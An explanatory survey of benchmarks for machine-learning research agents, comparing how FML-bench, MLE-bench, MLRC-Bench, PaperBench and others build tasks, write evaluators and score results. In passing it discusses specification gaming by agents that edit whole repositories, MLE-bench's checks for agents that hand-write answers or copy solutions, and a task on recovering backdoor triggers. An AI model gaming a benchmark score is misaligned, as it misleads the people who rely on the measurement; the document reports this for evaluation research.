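# Benchmarks for machine-learning research agents built from existing research codebases, and whether they scale

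## What does it mean to build an agent benchmark from a research codebase?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit code, run experiments and act on the results. Several groups have built agent benchmarks for machine learning, in which the agent trains models or improves the methods for training them, and the score measures how well the result performs.

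Some of these benchmarks take their tasks from research repositories, meaning the published code of a machine-learning paper or research library, including the scripts that train and evaluate its models. The agent receives a repository containing a working method and must improve that method. Supporters of this design give two reasons for it. The first is that the tasks resemble what researchers do, since a lot of research starts from somebody else's code. The second is scalability: the benchmark should be easy to expand, because a repository that already trains and evaluates its own models saves the benchmark's makers much of the work of writing a task. The scalability argument is harder to check.

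### The parts of a benchmark

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) includes a task about forgetting. A neural network learns to recognise handwritten digits in five groups, one after another, and tends to forget the early digits as it learns the later ones. The repository contains a known remedy, Synaptic Intelligence, which slows changes to the weights that mattered for earlier groups. The network reaches an average accuracy of 0.271 with this method, and the agent has to improve on that.

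The *task statement* sets out the objective, the metric and the constraints. In FML-bench, it also gives the agent the role of "an ambitious AI PhD student".

Benchmarks differ most in the *starting code* they give the agent. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) provides the description and dataset of a contest from Kaggle, a data-science competition website, but no model code. *ML Research Benchmark* (Kenney, 2024) withholds starter code to encourage the agent to do its own research. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) provides code from seven research competitions, rewritten in one standard layout, and lets the agent edit only the folder that holds the method. FML-bench provides the complete repository, a list of files worth changing and a list of code the agent must not change.

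The benchmark's makers split the *data*. The agent may see its scores on the validation set while it works, and the makers keep back the test set for the final score. Competition organisers often don't release their test answers, so anyone who reuses a competition has to make a new test set from the public training data. Chan and colleagues usually take 10% of it, and *DSBench* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes 20%.

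The *baseline* is the existing method and its score, which the agent must beat. Benchmarks built from old competitions can instead compare the agent with the human entrants. In MLE-bench, an agent earns the bronze, silver or gold medal that its entry would have won on the original leaderboard.

The *evaluator* is the code that turns an agent's result into a score, and much of the argument about scalability depends on who writes it. A task-specific evaluator is one that the benchmark's makers write for a single task. *ML-Dev-Bench* (Padigela, Shah and Juyal, 2025) gives each of its 30 tasks its own validation logic, which may run tests on the agent's code, look for required files, measure a saved model's performance or query an online log. A native evaluator is the evaluation code that a research repository already contains. To use one, the makers need an adapter, a small piece of code that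 converts the repository's output into the benchmark's common format. The shared framework is everything the makers write once and use for every task (running, editing, logging, scoring). Extensibility means how little work it takes to add a task.

The *budget* limits the time or number of steps an agent has for an attempt. Chan and colleagues allow 24 hours per competition. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) compares four six-hour runs with two twelve-hour runs. FML-bench allows 100 steps, where a step is one run of the task's experiment after a change to the code. Other benchmarks may count something much smaller as a step, such as a single tool call, so step counts from different benchmarks are not comparable.

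An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that controls how the model searches, stores information and uses tools. A benchmark score measures the two together, and the scaffold can matter as much as the model. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of competitions when run in a scaffold designed for Kaggle contests, but in only 0.8% when run in one general-purpose scaffold.

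Finally, an accuracy and an error rate do not average, so the makers rescale each gain before they combine tasks. The result is a normalized improvement:

normalized improvement = (agent's score − baseline's score) ÷ scale

The sign of the gain flips for metrics where lower is better. Papers scale the gain differently. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in the second *FML-bench* paper, divide it by the distance between the best and worst possible values of the metric. Moukpe and colleagues divide it by the baseline, and Zhang and colleagues divide it by the distance from the baseline to the best human entry. Suppose an agent lifts the accuracy on the forgetting task from 0.271 to 0.542, and the best human had reached 0.813. The agent's score would be 27% on the first scale, 100% on the second and 50% on the third. The first two groups count any result below the baseline as zero, but Zhang and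 colleagues allow negative scores, and one agent scored −94.7 on a task about making a model unlearn data.

### Two distinctions

Comparisons of these benchmarks often run together what the agent works on and where the tasks came from.

A research problem concerns a general aspect of learning methods, such as generalization or forgetting. The benchmark's makers pose it as "improve this method". An applied task is specific to one use case, such as predicting house prices from a given dataset. Zou and colleagues call such tasks application-oriented.

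The other distinction is where the tasks come from. Some makers start from an existing code repository or a past competition, while others write the tasks by hand. The best-known handmade example is RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks in AI research and development. Moukpe and colleagues mention writing custom code for graphics processors as a typical task. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead collects 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects and uses the projects' own tests for evaluation. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also uses existing repositories, but covers the engineering that keeps a machine-learning product running.

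| Benchmark | What the agent works on | Where the tasks come from | Tasks | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FML-bench | research problems | existing repositories | 8, later 18 | Zou and colleagues |
| DeltaML-Bench | research problems | existing repositories | 48 | Moukpe and colleagues |
| MLRC-Bench | research problems | existing competitions | 7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | applied tasks | existing competitions | 75 | Chan and colleagues |
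| DSBench | applied tasks | existing competitions | 540 | Jing and colleagues |
| SWE-bench | software repair | existing repositories | 2,294 | Jimenez and colleagues |
| MLOps-Bench | applied tasks | existing repositories | 212 | Tran and colleagues |
| RE-Bench | AI research and development | handmade | 7 | Zou and colleagues |
| ML-Dev-Bench | applied tasks | handmade | 30 | Padigela and colleagues |

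A benchmark built from real codebases does not necessarily set research tasks. The 212 tasks in MLOps-Bench come from 31 real machine-learning repositories, but an agent might add a check for malformed inputs or make a monitoring alert fire at the right threshold, which is not research on learning methods. *ML-Bench*, by Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), is even further from research. It draws on 18 repositories, but the agent only has to use the code correctly, with the arguments a user asks for.

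The labels in the second column are less clear-cut than they look in the table. MLRC-Bench includes rainfall prediction from satellite data and the recommendation of a shopper's next product, which sound like use cases. Zhang and colleagues count them as research because they screened the competitions for problems that call for a new method, leaving out those that an exhaustive search over settings or a standard algorithm would solve. DeltaML-Bench also has tasks on industrial defect detection and wireless sensing. Conversely, every research problem in FML-bench is scored on one particular dataset. "Research problem" thus describes how a benchmark's makers chose and framed a task, and does not guarantee that the agent will do anything deeper than adjust a learning rate.

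"Existing" needs a similar caveat, because it describes where a problem came from and indicates little about how much work it takes to turn it into a benchmark task. Chan and colleagues describe MLE-bench as "carefully handcrafted", although every one of its competitions had already taken place. They started with 5,673 completed competitions, screened 586 by hand, built new test sets where necessary and implemented the grading for the 75 they kept. Jimenez and colleagues could automate far more. They took about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept those that resolved a reported issue, touched the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. In October 2023 they wrote that extending the collection needs "minimal human intervention". FML-bench applies much the same hope to machine-learning research, where no test suite gives a pass or fail and evaluation usually requires a training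 run followed by a measurement.

### FML-bench and its versions

The first version of FML-bench, published by Zou and colleagues in October 2025, states the argument most clearly. They criticized earlier benchmarks because Kaggle-style tasks mostly reward engineering, such as preparing input features and routine model training. They built their own benchmark on four principles.

- Fundamental problems: each task concerns a general difficulty of machine learning, and no single application defines it.
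- Real codebases: the agent works in a repository that researchers already use, with all its quirks, and not in a tidy script made for the occasion.
- Extensibility by construction: because the repository brings its own training and evaluation code, a new task should need little more than a way to run that code and convert its output.
- Low coding barrier: the agent starts from a working baseline, so that a good idea is less likely to fail for want of plumbing.

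The eight original tasks follow, each with its repository, its baseline method and the score that the agent had to beat.

- Generalization: DomainBed, with empirical risk minimization, which is ordinary training to reduce average error. The model sees coloured digits whose colours mislead it in the test setting. Accuracy 0.225.
- Data efficiency: Easy-Few-Shot-Learning, with Prototypical Networks, which classify an image by its distance from the average of a few labelled examples. Accuracy 0.655.
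- Representation learning: Lightly, with MoCo, which learns image features without labels. A simple classifier on top of those features reaches an accuracy of 0.756.
- Continual learning: Continual-Learning, with Synaptic Intelligence, on the forgetting task. Accuracy 0.271.
- Causality: CausalML, with DragonNet, a network that estimates the effect of a treatment. Error 0.206, where lower is better.
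- Robustness: Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, with dp-instahide, a defence against poisoned training data. Defence score 0.697, which combines accuracy on clean data with resistance to the attack.
- Privacy: PrivacyMeter, with the image classifier Wide-ResNet-28-2. An attacker tries to tell which images the classifier trained on, and the attack scores 0.811, where 0.5 is guesswork.
- Fairness: AIF360, with Adversarial Debiasing, on census data. The gap in error rates between groups is 0.147, where lower is better.

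The methods are mostly classics and the datasets are small. Zou and colleagues wanted baselines that researchers recognise but that still leave plenty of room for improvement, and they required each one to train and evaluate within two hours. Anything larger would be impractical, because an agent runs 100 experiments per attempt and makes three attempts at each task.

A revision dated 26 February 2026 keeps the eight problems but changes some of the data. The fairness task now uses COMPAS, a dataset on predicting whether defendants will reoffend, instead of census records, and the robustness task includes a wider range of attacks. The October version scored agents partly on their "academic contribution rate", the share of successful steps that another language model classified as new ideas rather than engineering. The revision drops that measure and gives more weight to exploration diversity,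 which measures how much an agent's successive versions of the code differ from one another. Extensibility still appears in the text but has no row of its own in the revision's table of design goals.

In May 2026 the group published a successor under the same short name. Zou and colleagues' new version has 18 tasks in ten domains, and adds machine unlearning and federated learning (training across many separate data holders). Nine of the ten new tasks come from repositories that the first version did not use, and the tenth adds a second dataset to DomainBed. A single validation run has to finish within 40 minutes on one graphics processor. The paper also has a different purpose, which is to compare the search strategies of six agents. All six use the same code editor and experiment runner, so that differences in score come from strategy.

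The May version changed how the best result is selected, which affects how reliable the scores are. In October 2025, Zou and colleagues picked the best of an agent's three attempts by its score on the test set, which favours lucky results. In the May version, the agent sees only validation scores, and the framework selects the code that scored best on them and evaluates it on the test set once, at the end of each run.

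The design has grown from eight tasks to 18 in about seven months, which is at least consistent with the scalability argument. The growth doesn't show whether the tasks measure the right thing, since higher accuracy on five groups of digits may or may not be informative about forgetting in larger models. It also doesn't show whether tasks are easy to add, since somebody still has to get old research code to run, settle on a baseline and protect the files that compute the score. The scores may also be hard to trust, because an agent that can edit a whole repository has many opportunities for specification gaming, which means raising the measured score by means that do not achieve the task's purpose.

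## Why test agents on fundamental research problems rather than applied engineering tasks?

Zou and colleagues defend research problems on grounds of validity, meaning that a score should measure the ability people take it to measure. For a research agent, that ability is improving machine-learning methods. They think competition tasks measure it poorly, and their argument runs roughly like this:

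1. A Kaggle-style competition mostly rewards the work around the model: preparing input features, handling data and writing predictions to a file in the required format.
2. The agent starts with a dataset and a description, so it has to write the whole program itself, and a bug anywhere in that program can sink a good idea.
3. A low score therefore doesn't show that the agent is bad at research. Its idea may have been sound and its code broken.
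4. If the agent starts from a working method, and the task calls for a better one, the score depends more on the idea.

High scores are ambiguous for the same reason, since an agent can win a medal with routine engineering done well. Zhang and colleagues also complain that Kaggle contests are easy to score but rarely require anything new. They object just as much to the opposite extreme, in which an agent writes a whole research paper and a language model reviews it, because there is no reliable baseline to compare the result with.

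The argument combines a claim about the problem with a claim about the starting code, but a benchmark can vary one without the other. It could supply a working baseline for a Kaggle contest, for example, while *ML Research Benchmark* sets research problems without starter code. If broken code is the main worry, supplying code would help with applied tasks just as much. The case for research problems in particular therefore depends on whether they reward a different kind of work.

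### A taxi fare and a coloured digit

In one of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench, the agent must predict taxi fares in New York City. It receives a table of past rides with the pickup time, the coordinates of both ends of the trip, the number of passengers and the fare. Whether it earns a medal depends on the average size of its error, in dollars, on other rides. A sensible entrant would remove rides with impossible coordinates, compute the length of each trip, flag trips to the airports and then tune a standard model. This work is useful, but it would teach researchers little about machine learning itself.

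The generalization task in FML-bench uses handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the network has to decide whether each digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Colour predicts the answer better than shape does in the training images, but the link between colour and answer is reversed in the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way learns to rely on colour, so the baseline gets 22.5% of the test images right, while random guessing would get about half.

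To do better, the agent needs a way to find out which clue to trust. In the May 2026 version by Zou and colleagues, the network trains on two sets of images, and colour is a less reliable guide in one set than in the other, a difference that a good method could exploit. The DomainBed repository already trains the network and reports its accuracy, so the agent doesn't have to load data or format a submission. Under the task statement, the agent may improve the training algorithm or propose an entirely new one, as long as it maintains accuracy on the familiar kind of image.

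An entrant in the taxi contest could invent a new learning method, and an agent working on the digits could spend all 100 steps adjusting the learning rate. The tasks differ in which approach is likely to work. That difference looks real to both method researchers and engineers, but it is one of degree.

There is little direct evidence that testing agents on research problems rather than engineering tasks changes the results. Zou and colleagues ran their agents only on FML-bench, so neither of their papers shows whether an agent that does well in competitions does badly on research problems. The closest evidence comes from MLE-bench, where GPT-4o's medal rate was about ten times higher in a scaffold designed for Kaggle than in a general-purpose one. The model's knowledge of machine learning was the same both times, so a low competition score can have causes other than a lack of that knowledge.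 But scaffolds also matter on FML-bench, where six agents with the same language model had average normalized improvements ranging from 0.132 to 0.193 in the May version.

### How much coding difficulty remains

If a working baseline removes the coding barrier, most of the agents' experiments should run. FML-bench measures this with the step success rate, the share of executed steps that finish without an error and produce a valid result. In the February 2026 revision, Zou and colleagues reported average rates between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the agent and its language model, which means that more than a third of steps failed at the low end.

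Success rates differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the forgetting task, 82% to 100% of steps succeeded, compared with 4% to 21% on the fairness task. AIDE, an agent that searches through a tree of code versions, had the lowest rate when running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only about three of its roughly 70 steps on the fairness task gave a valid result, but its best attempt reduced the gap in error rates between groups from 0.379 to 0.092. An agent can therefore crash often and still make a large gain, at least where the baseline leaves a lot of room for improvement.

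The success rate also misses failures in which AIDE wrote new classes or components that the rest of the program never called. Those experiments ran without errors but only measured the baseline again. On the generalization and data-efficiency tasks, AIDE finished with exactly the baseline's score with either of two language models. Zou and colleagues suspect this happened because AIDE edits one file at a time, while research code is usually spread over many.

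We can't conclude that AIDE had no good ideas about generalization, because its ideas may never have reached the running code. Zou and colleagues object to the same ambiguity in competition scores. Agents on FML-bench don't have to write a program, but they must understand someone else's, which may be harder for some agents. Researchers face the same difficulty, so the task is realistic, but it is less clear that the coding barrier is low.

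In the May version by Zou and colleagues, where all six agents share one code editor, between 73% and 89% of steps produced a valid result. These figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the new ratio is out of all 100 steps and excludes results that break a task's constraints. Zou and colleagues separate failures into runtime errors, experiments that exceed the time limit and experiments that finish with an invalid score. Only the first is plainly a coding problem. An agent that keeps proposing experiments too large for its budget has poor research judgement, and a benchmark should probably penalise that.

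### Trying to count the research

A better score doesn't reveal whether the agent found a new method or a better setting for an old one. The October version of FML-bench tried to measure this with the academic contribution rate. A language model, Qwen3, labelled each change to the code as either "academic" or "engineering", and Zou and colleagues calculated:

academic contribution rate = academic steps ÷ successful steps

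If an agent takes 100 steps, 80 of them succeed and Qwen3 labels 60 of those academic, the rate is 0.75.

A rate like this is hard to compare between agents. In the February revision, The AI Scientist, an agent that proposes a batch of research ideas and tests them one by one, completed all 100 steps on every task. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, stopped early and completed about seven on average. With seven successful steps, changing one label changes the rate by 0.14. Claude Code also ran on a different language model from the other agents, so a difference in the rate could come from either the model or the agent's design.

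The formula has its own problems. It leaves out failed steps, so an agent whose ambitious changes crash while its small adjustments run will appear less academic than it is. It also ignores whether a change helped. An agent could score 1.0 by proposing new loss functions that all make the network worse. And because there are only two labels, a change that mixes both kinds has to be counted as one or the other.

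Language models may also be unreliable judges of research. Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to rate agents' solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including innovativeness. Innovativeness ratings had almost no correlation with measured performance (−0.06), and agents that generally did worse than the baseline often got favourable ratings. Sorting changes into two types is easier than rating their quality, so this doesn't show that Qwen3's labels were wrong. But it suggests that a high academic contribution rate is a poor predictor of how well an agent will do.

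The February revision dropped the rate but kept a smaller analysis, in which Zou and colleagues sorted the agents' best and worst changes by type. Changing the algorithm seems to be a common way both to succeed and to fail. Such changes made up 12 of The AI Scientist's 16 best changes and 9 of its 16 worst. For AIDE, they made up 10 of the 12 best and 6 of the 16 worst.

For the May version, one PhD student hand-labelled the changes at five randomly chosen steps from every run, 1,620 changes in total. Zou and colleagues report that all six agents mostly made "algorithmic" changes. Their definition covers new losses and update rules, but also changes of optimizer or learning-rate schedule, which many researchers would call tuning. Because only one person labelled the changes, there is no way to check whether someone else would have classified them the same way. Zou and colleagues also conclude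 that the type of change does not predict performance, so the labels are better read as a description of the agents' habits than as a measure of research ability.

### Research problems without research repositories

MLRC-Bench shows that a benchmark can set research problems without giving the agent an unmodified research repository. Its seven tasks come from competitions at machine-learning conferences and workshops between 2022 and 2024. In one task, the agent must merge several language models, and in another it must recover the hidden phrases that trigger bad behaviour in a tampered model. Zhang and colleagues made it possible to test a method with a single command.

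MLRC-Bench includes a human result to aim for, which FML-bench lacks. Its scale sets the baseline at 0 and the best human entry at 100. On FML-bench, it is hard to tell whether a gain of five percentage points over a classic baseline is impressive.

The best agent, Gemini-exp-1206 in a general-purpose scaffold called MLAB, closed only 9.3% of the gap on average, even though Zhang and colleagues gave each agent eight trials per task and counted the best one. Llama 3.1 405B closed 6.3%, GPT-4o 5.4% and o3-mini 4.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged −5.2% because of one very poor result on machine unlearning.

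Even 9.3% overstates how well the best agent did on most tasks, because about two thirds of that average comes from rainfall prediction, where the agent closed 43.1% of the gap. Without that task, its average would be 3.7%. GPT-4o did even better on rainfall, with 47.5%, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because similar solutions are readily available online. The agents' other notable gains were on recovering hidden triggers, where the baseline was little better than guessing. On most of the remaining tasks, the agents improved on the baseline only slightly or did worse.

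To test whether bad ideas or bad code caused GPT-4o's low scores, Zhang and colleagues gave it ideas from leading papers and from the reports of top competitors. If bad ideas had been the main problem, the scores should have risen sharply, but the average fell from 5.4% to 3.5%. With ideas generated by another AI system, it rose to 7.1%.

The averages are misleading because they depend so much on two tasks. With human ideas, GPT-4o's score fell from 47.5 to 12.3 on rainfall but rose from −18.0 to 6.8 on unlearning. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often an agent closed at least 5% of the gap in a given number of trials. By that measure, good ideas helped, and human ideas helped more than AI-generated ones. These results suggest that better ideas raised the chance of a modest success but did not reliably produce a large one.

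The agents had trouble with execution. The Gemini agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running code, and 11.5% of all its steps failed because it called a tool with the wrong arguments. As the agents refined their solutions, the code became longer and slower without improving in proportion. These problems arose even though the code was tidy and the agents had only one folder to edit. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that coding trouble can hide research ability, but they also suggest that providing a working baseline does not eliminate that trouble.

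The language models in these experiments date from the second half of 2024 and January 2025. The 9.3% measures what agents could do then, and it would be unwise to use it as an estimate for agents at the end of 2026.

The two arguments for FML-bench, that it sets research problems and that it builds them from repositories, are independent. A well-chosen competition can also set research problems, and it comes with human scores. A repository is preferable only if it is more realistic or takes less work to turn into a task.

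### Engineering is part of research

Research labs do a lot of engineering, and an agent that can't do it is of limited use to them. On this view, a benchmark that removes the engineering measures only part of what research involves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) gives some idea of what a lab asks of its agents. OpenAI estimated how often coding agents complete research tasks inside the company without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its output to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, describes the agents as great at watching tests and shaky at writing core code.

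The estimates also depend on the size of the task:

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, which is another reason not to rely on results from early 2025. Earlier in the year, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful longer tasks (four to eight hours), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers OpenAI's September report.

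These success rates show that OpenAI counts plenty of engineering as research, and that an agent can succeed three times as often at one kind of work as at another. An agent's score on improving a known method is therefore not enough to judge how useful it would be to a lab. If agents fail most often at serving code, a benchmark without any serving code will miss one of their main limitations. The success rates don't show how researchers divide their time between engineering and ideas.

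This objection is a good argument for testing engineering, but a poor one for using Kaggle contests to do it. Cleaning a table of taxi rides has little in common with writing the software that serves a large language model, and neither MLE-bench nor FML-bench includes the latter. Someone who accepts the objection should want benchmarks to include tasks from a lab's engineering work alongside tasks that test ideas.

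Zou and colleagues can also reply that their aim is to separate the quality of an agent's ideas from the quality of its code. A lab that knows its agent has good ideas but writes bad code can work on improving the code, whereas a single score for the whole job would not show which was weak. This is right in principle, but the crashes and unused code in their own experiments show that the separation is still incomplete.

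### Tuning and old datasets

A harder problem for FML-bench is that "improve this method" doesn't specify how. Synaptic Intelligence, the baseline in the forgetting task, has a setting that controls how strongly the network protects its old weights. Trying ten values of that setting is tuning. Writing a rule that adjusts the setting during training looks more like a new method, and choosing a different value for each layer is somewhere in between. The best agent in the February revision raised accuracy on this task from 0.271 to 0.781, but we can't tell from the scores alone which kind of change produced the gain.

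Zhang and colleagues' screening of competitions reduces what agents can gain from tuning, but it relies on judgement made in advance, and agents may find shortcuts that the benchmark's makers did not expect.

An agent may also make a real change of method without inventing anything. Several of the repositories in FML-bench are libraries of many competing methods. Solo-learn, for example, collects methods for learning image features without labels, and the agent has to improve on one of them, Barlow Twins. It could raise the score by borrowing an idea from another method in the library. A good researcher would try that early on, but it shows knowledge of the field more than originality.

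Of the 18 tasks in the May version, 11 use MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, collections of small images that researchers have worked on for well over a decade. Only one task involves a large language model, and that model is small by current standards, with about a billion parameters. Yet Zhang and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for using problems that don't represent recent research, and give image classification on CIFAR-10 as an example.

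The reason for using small datasets is mostly practical, since an agent has to run 100 experiments per attempt. Small datasets can also isolate a difficulty that would be hard to see in a bigger system. Because the coloured digits are artificial, researchers can be sure that colour is what misleads the network.

The same simplicity limits what can be concluded from a gain. A quarter of the coloured-digit images are deliberately mislabelled, so a network that goes by shape alone can't get much more than 75% right. In the May version, the best single run reached about 74%, which leaves almost no room to improve by using shape alone, although no agent averaged more than about 53% over its three runs. In the February revision, two quite different agents both finished with an accuracy of exactly 0.5036. That is more than double the baseline, but it is also about what a network would score by giving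 the same answer for every image, so the gain may have nothing to do with generalization.

Neither FML-bench paper tests whether the agents' improvements carry over to larger models or newer data. Until someone does, the word "fundamental" fits the questions behind the tasks better than the agents' results. MLRC-Bench has only seven tasks, and some look like applications, but its competitions on merging language models and recovering hidden triggers are closer to current research than most FML-bench tasks.

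## What does a separately written evaluator cost, and what does it buy?

The case for building benchmarks from repositories also rests on the claim that reusing a repository's own evaluator saves work. In October 2025, Zou and colleagues criticised *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier benchmarks in the field, because each task needed its own evaluator, which they thought would limit the benchmark's growth. How much work reuse saves depends on how much of the effort of making a task goes into the evaluator.

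### The work behind one task

Chan and colleagues document the work of building MLE-bench for each competition. At least two engineers screened each of the 75 competitions kept for the benchmark before the rest of the work began.

Splitting the data was often mechanical, but a random 10% test set would have spoiled some tasks. In a contest on lung disease, Chan and colleagues put all of a patient's records on the same side of the split, since a model could otherwise learn to recognise the patient. In a contest on a fashion retailer's sales, they used the last seven days of transactions as the test set. The contest on reading ancient scrolls had only three training samples, so they moved one to the test set. The taxi contest had 55 million rides for training and 9,914 for testing. They kept the test set at its original size because a 10% split would have made it 5.5 million rides.

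They then wrote scoring code from each contest's description. Many contests use a standard metric, but some don't. In one, the agent predicts the strength of magnetic interactions between atoms, and the metric is:

score = average, over all types of interaction, of log(mean absolute error for that type)

Because of the logarithm, a 1% smaller error on a rare type of interaction improves the score as much as a 1% smaller error on a common one. A scorer that pooled the errors would reward agents for concentrating on the common types. The code for the logarithmic score is short, but someone has to write it correctly.

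A benchmark that limits which solutions are allowed has to enforce those limits. In MLE-bench, an agent must train a model and may not fill in the answers from memory or copy a published solution. Chan and colleagues used a plagiarism detector to compare the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the contest, and a language model to search the agent's logs for broken rules. The language model flagged 14.1% of the medal-winning entries by OpenAI's o1-preview for writing the answers by hand. People reviewed every flag and found only false alarms, so the automatic check still required human labour.

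The reference scores come from Kaggle's leaderboards. Chan and colleagues used each contest's private leaderboard because entries sometimes overfit the public one. They also copied Kaggle's medal rules, which depend on how many teams enter. Bronze goes to the top 40% when there are fewer than 250 teams, but to the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more.

Finally, they tested the scorer by checking that Kaggle's sample submissions scored similarly on the old and new test sets, and that gold-medal entries still got results in line with the leaderboard. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the contests came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of contests with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals, so it probably wasn't just recalling solutions to contests it recognised.

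Only one of these jobs is writing the evaluator in the narrow sense. The others are choosing data, setting rules, finding something to compare results with, and checking that the score measures what it should.

### A short script for each task

*MLAgentBench* has a simpler design. Each of its 13 tasks is a folder containing the files the agent starts with and hidden scripts that download the data and score the result. For most tasks, the agent saves its predictions to a file and the script scores them. The main result is the success rate, the share of runs that beat the starter code by more than 10%.

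A script that computes accuracy from a file of predictions takes little work to write. In the first version of *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (2023), Huang and colleagues wrote that their format makes it easy to add tasks, but Zou and colleagues deny this.

But some questions are hard to score. The 2023 version had 15 tasks, and in two of them the agent had to write research tools, one for reviewing literature and one for producing bibliography entries. Neither had a numerical score, so Huang and colleagues left them out of their charts. Two other tasks were about making code run faster, so accuracy would have been the wrong measure. The effort needed to write an evaluator therefore depends on the question behind the task.

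Using the same 10% threshold for every task saves work, but it makes the choice of baseline matter a great deal. A 10% relative gain is easy if the starter code barely beats guessing and impossible if its accuracy is already 95%, so the benchmark's makers still have to think about each task.

MLAgentBench's results are now out of date. The best agent, running on Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5% of runs on average, with rates from 100% on older datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle contests. The benchmark's design has lasted better, and *MLToolBench* (September 2026) still uses its set of actions as a starting point.

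Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) describe a similar suite in *1GC-7RC*. Its seven tasks include modelling Shakespeare's text, classifying small images and predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV. For each task, the team wrote a baseline training script and a locked script that prepares the data and computes a fixed metric. The agent gets 40 to 120 minutes on one graphics processor. The team ran seven agents five times on each task, for a total of 245 runs.

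Even a simple evaluator can fail to score a working model. The evaluator in 1GC-7RC loads the agent's saved model, so the agent must save it in the expected format. Six of the 245 runs produced no valid score. In three of those, the agent had compiled its model before saving it, which changed the names of the stored weights and prevented the evaluator from loading it. Kampa and colleagues kept the format requirement, left these three runs out of the average scores and counted them as failures in a separate success rate. This is defensible, since other agents compiled their models without this problem, but it means that an agent's average score has to be read together with its success rate.

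The suite's small budget also left weaknesses in its scoring. On four of the seven tasks, the final score uses the validation set. Agents can score their models on that data while they work, and the framework submits the best-scoring model, so the results are probably a little too high. The reference scores come from published papers with different training conditions, and the segmentation task has no reference score. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 69% on image classification, above the reference of 63%, although Kampa and colleagues call the references an "aspirational upper bound".

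Combining scores across tasks is another weak point. Kampa and colleagues divide each gain by the baseline and average the seven results. Opus 4.7 has the best average, +0.302, but image classification contributes nearly half of it because its baseline was very low. Time-series forecasting contributes about 1% because its baseline was already close to the published reference. Each metric is reasonable by itself, but the average mostly reflects how much room for improvement each baseline left.

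### Scoring functions and rubrics

RE-Bench also relies on numerical scores. Its seven tasks are more open-ended, and on most of them the agent can call a scoring function that measures its performance exactly (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *PaperBench*). Comparing agents with human experts is the expensive part. Kampa and colleagues give the time limit as eight hours per task. If an expert gets as long as an agent, one human attempt at every task takes 56 hours of skilled labour, and one attempt per task is too few to show how much experts vary.

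In the 2024 RE-Bench results, agents did better than the experts at first but fell behind when both had more time. The benchmark remains a standard point of comparison, and Kampa and colleagues listed it alongside MLE-bench and MLAgentBench in May 2026.

PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues, tests whether an agent can replicate an entire research paper from scratch, and no scoring function covers all of that. It uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference. The agent receives the paper but may not look at its authors' code repository.

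For each paper they wrote a rubric, which is a tree of requirements. The trunk is the replication of the whole paper, the branches are its main contributions, and the leaves are small criteria that a grader can mark as pass or fail. There are 8,316 leaves in total, or about 416 per paper. Each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

branch score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

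Suppose a paper has two branches, one with weight 3 for implementing the method and one with weight 1 for matching the results. An agent that satisfies half of the first and none of the second scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4, or 37.5%.

Writing the rubrics took longer than anything else in the project. Two research engineers drafted each one, colleagues reviewed it several times, and one of the paper's original authors checked it under a formal agreement. Starace and colleagues report that each paper took several weeks and "many tens of hours of labor". They approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. They also struggled to train others to write good enough rubrics, so hiring more staff might not have sped things up much.

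PaperBench uses a language model to grade replication attempts because an expert needed tens of hours to grade one. Assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour, an expert would cost $1,200 per attempt, compared with about $66 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

A grader like this also has to be tested. Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand, and the model agreed with them on 83% of the criteria. At that rate, it would get about 70 marks wrong on a rubric of average size. Many of these errors may cancel out in the final score, but not if the model is consistently too generous. Using o1 instead raised agreement only to 84% and cost more than ten times as much.

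The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the score is weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026. The expense has affected how other researchers use the benchmark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, uses a small subset of PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant in which the grader reads the agent's code but nobody runs it.

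### Building, upkeep and grading

| Benchmark | Tasks | How the makers score a result | Human comparison | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | 13 | a script for each task | none | no fixed limit |
| MLE-bench | 75 | a grader for each contest | Kaggle leaderboards | 24 hours |
| RE-Bench | 7 | scoring functions on most tasks | human experts | 8 hours |
| PaperBench | 20 | rubrics, which a language model applies | eight researchers, on 4 papers | 12 hours |
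| 1GC-7RC | 7 | a locked script for each task | none | 40–120 minutes |

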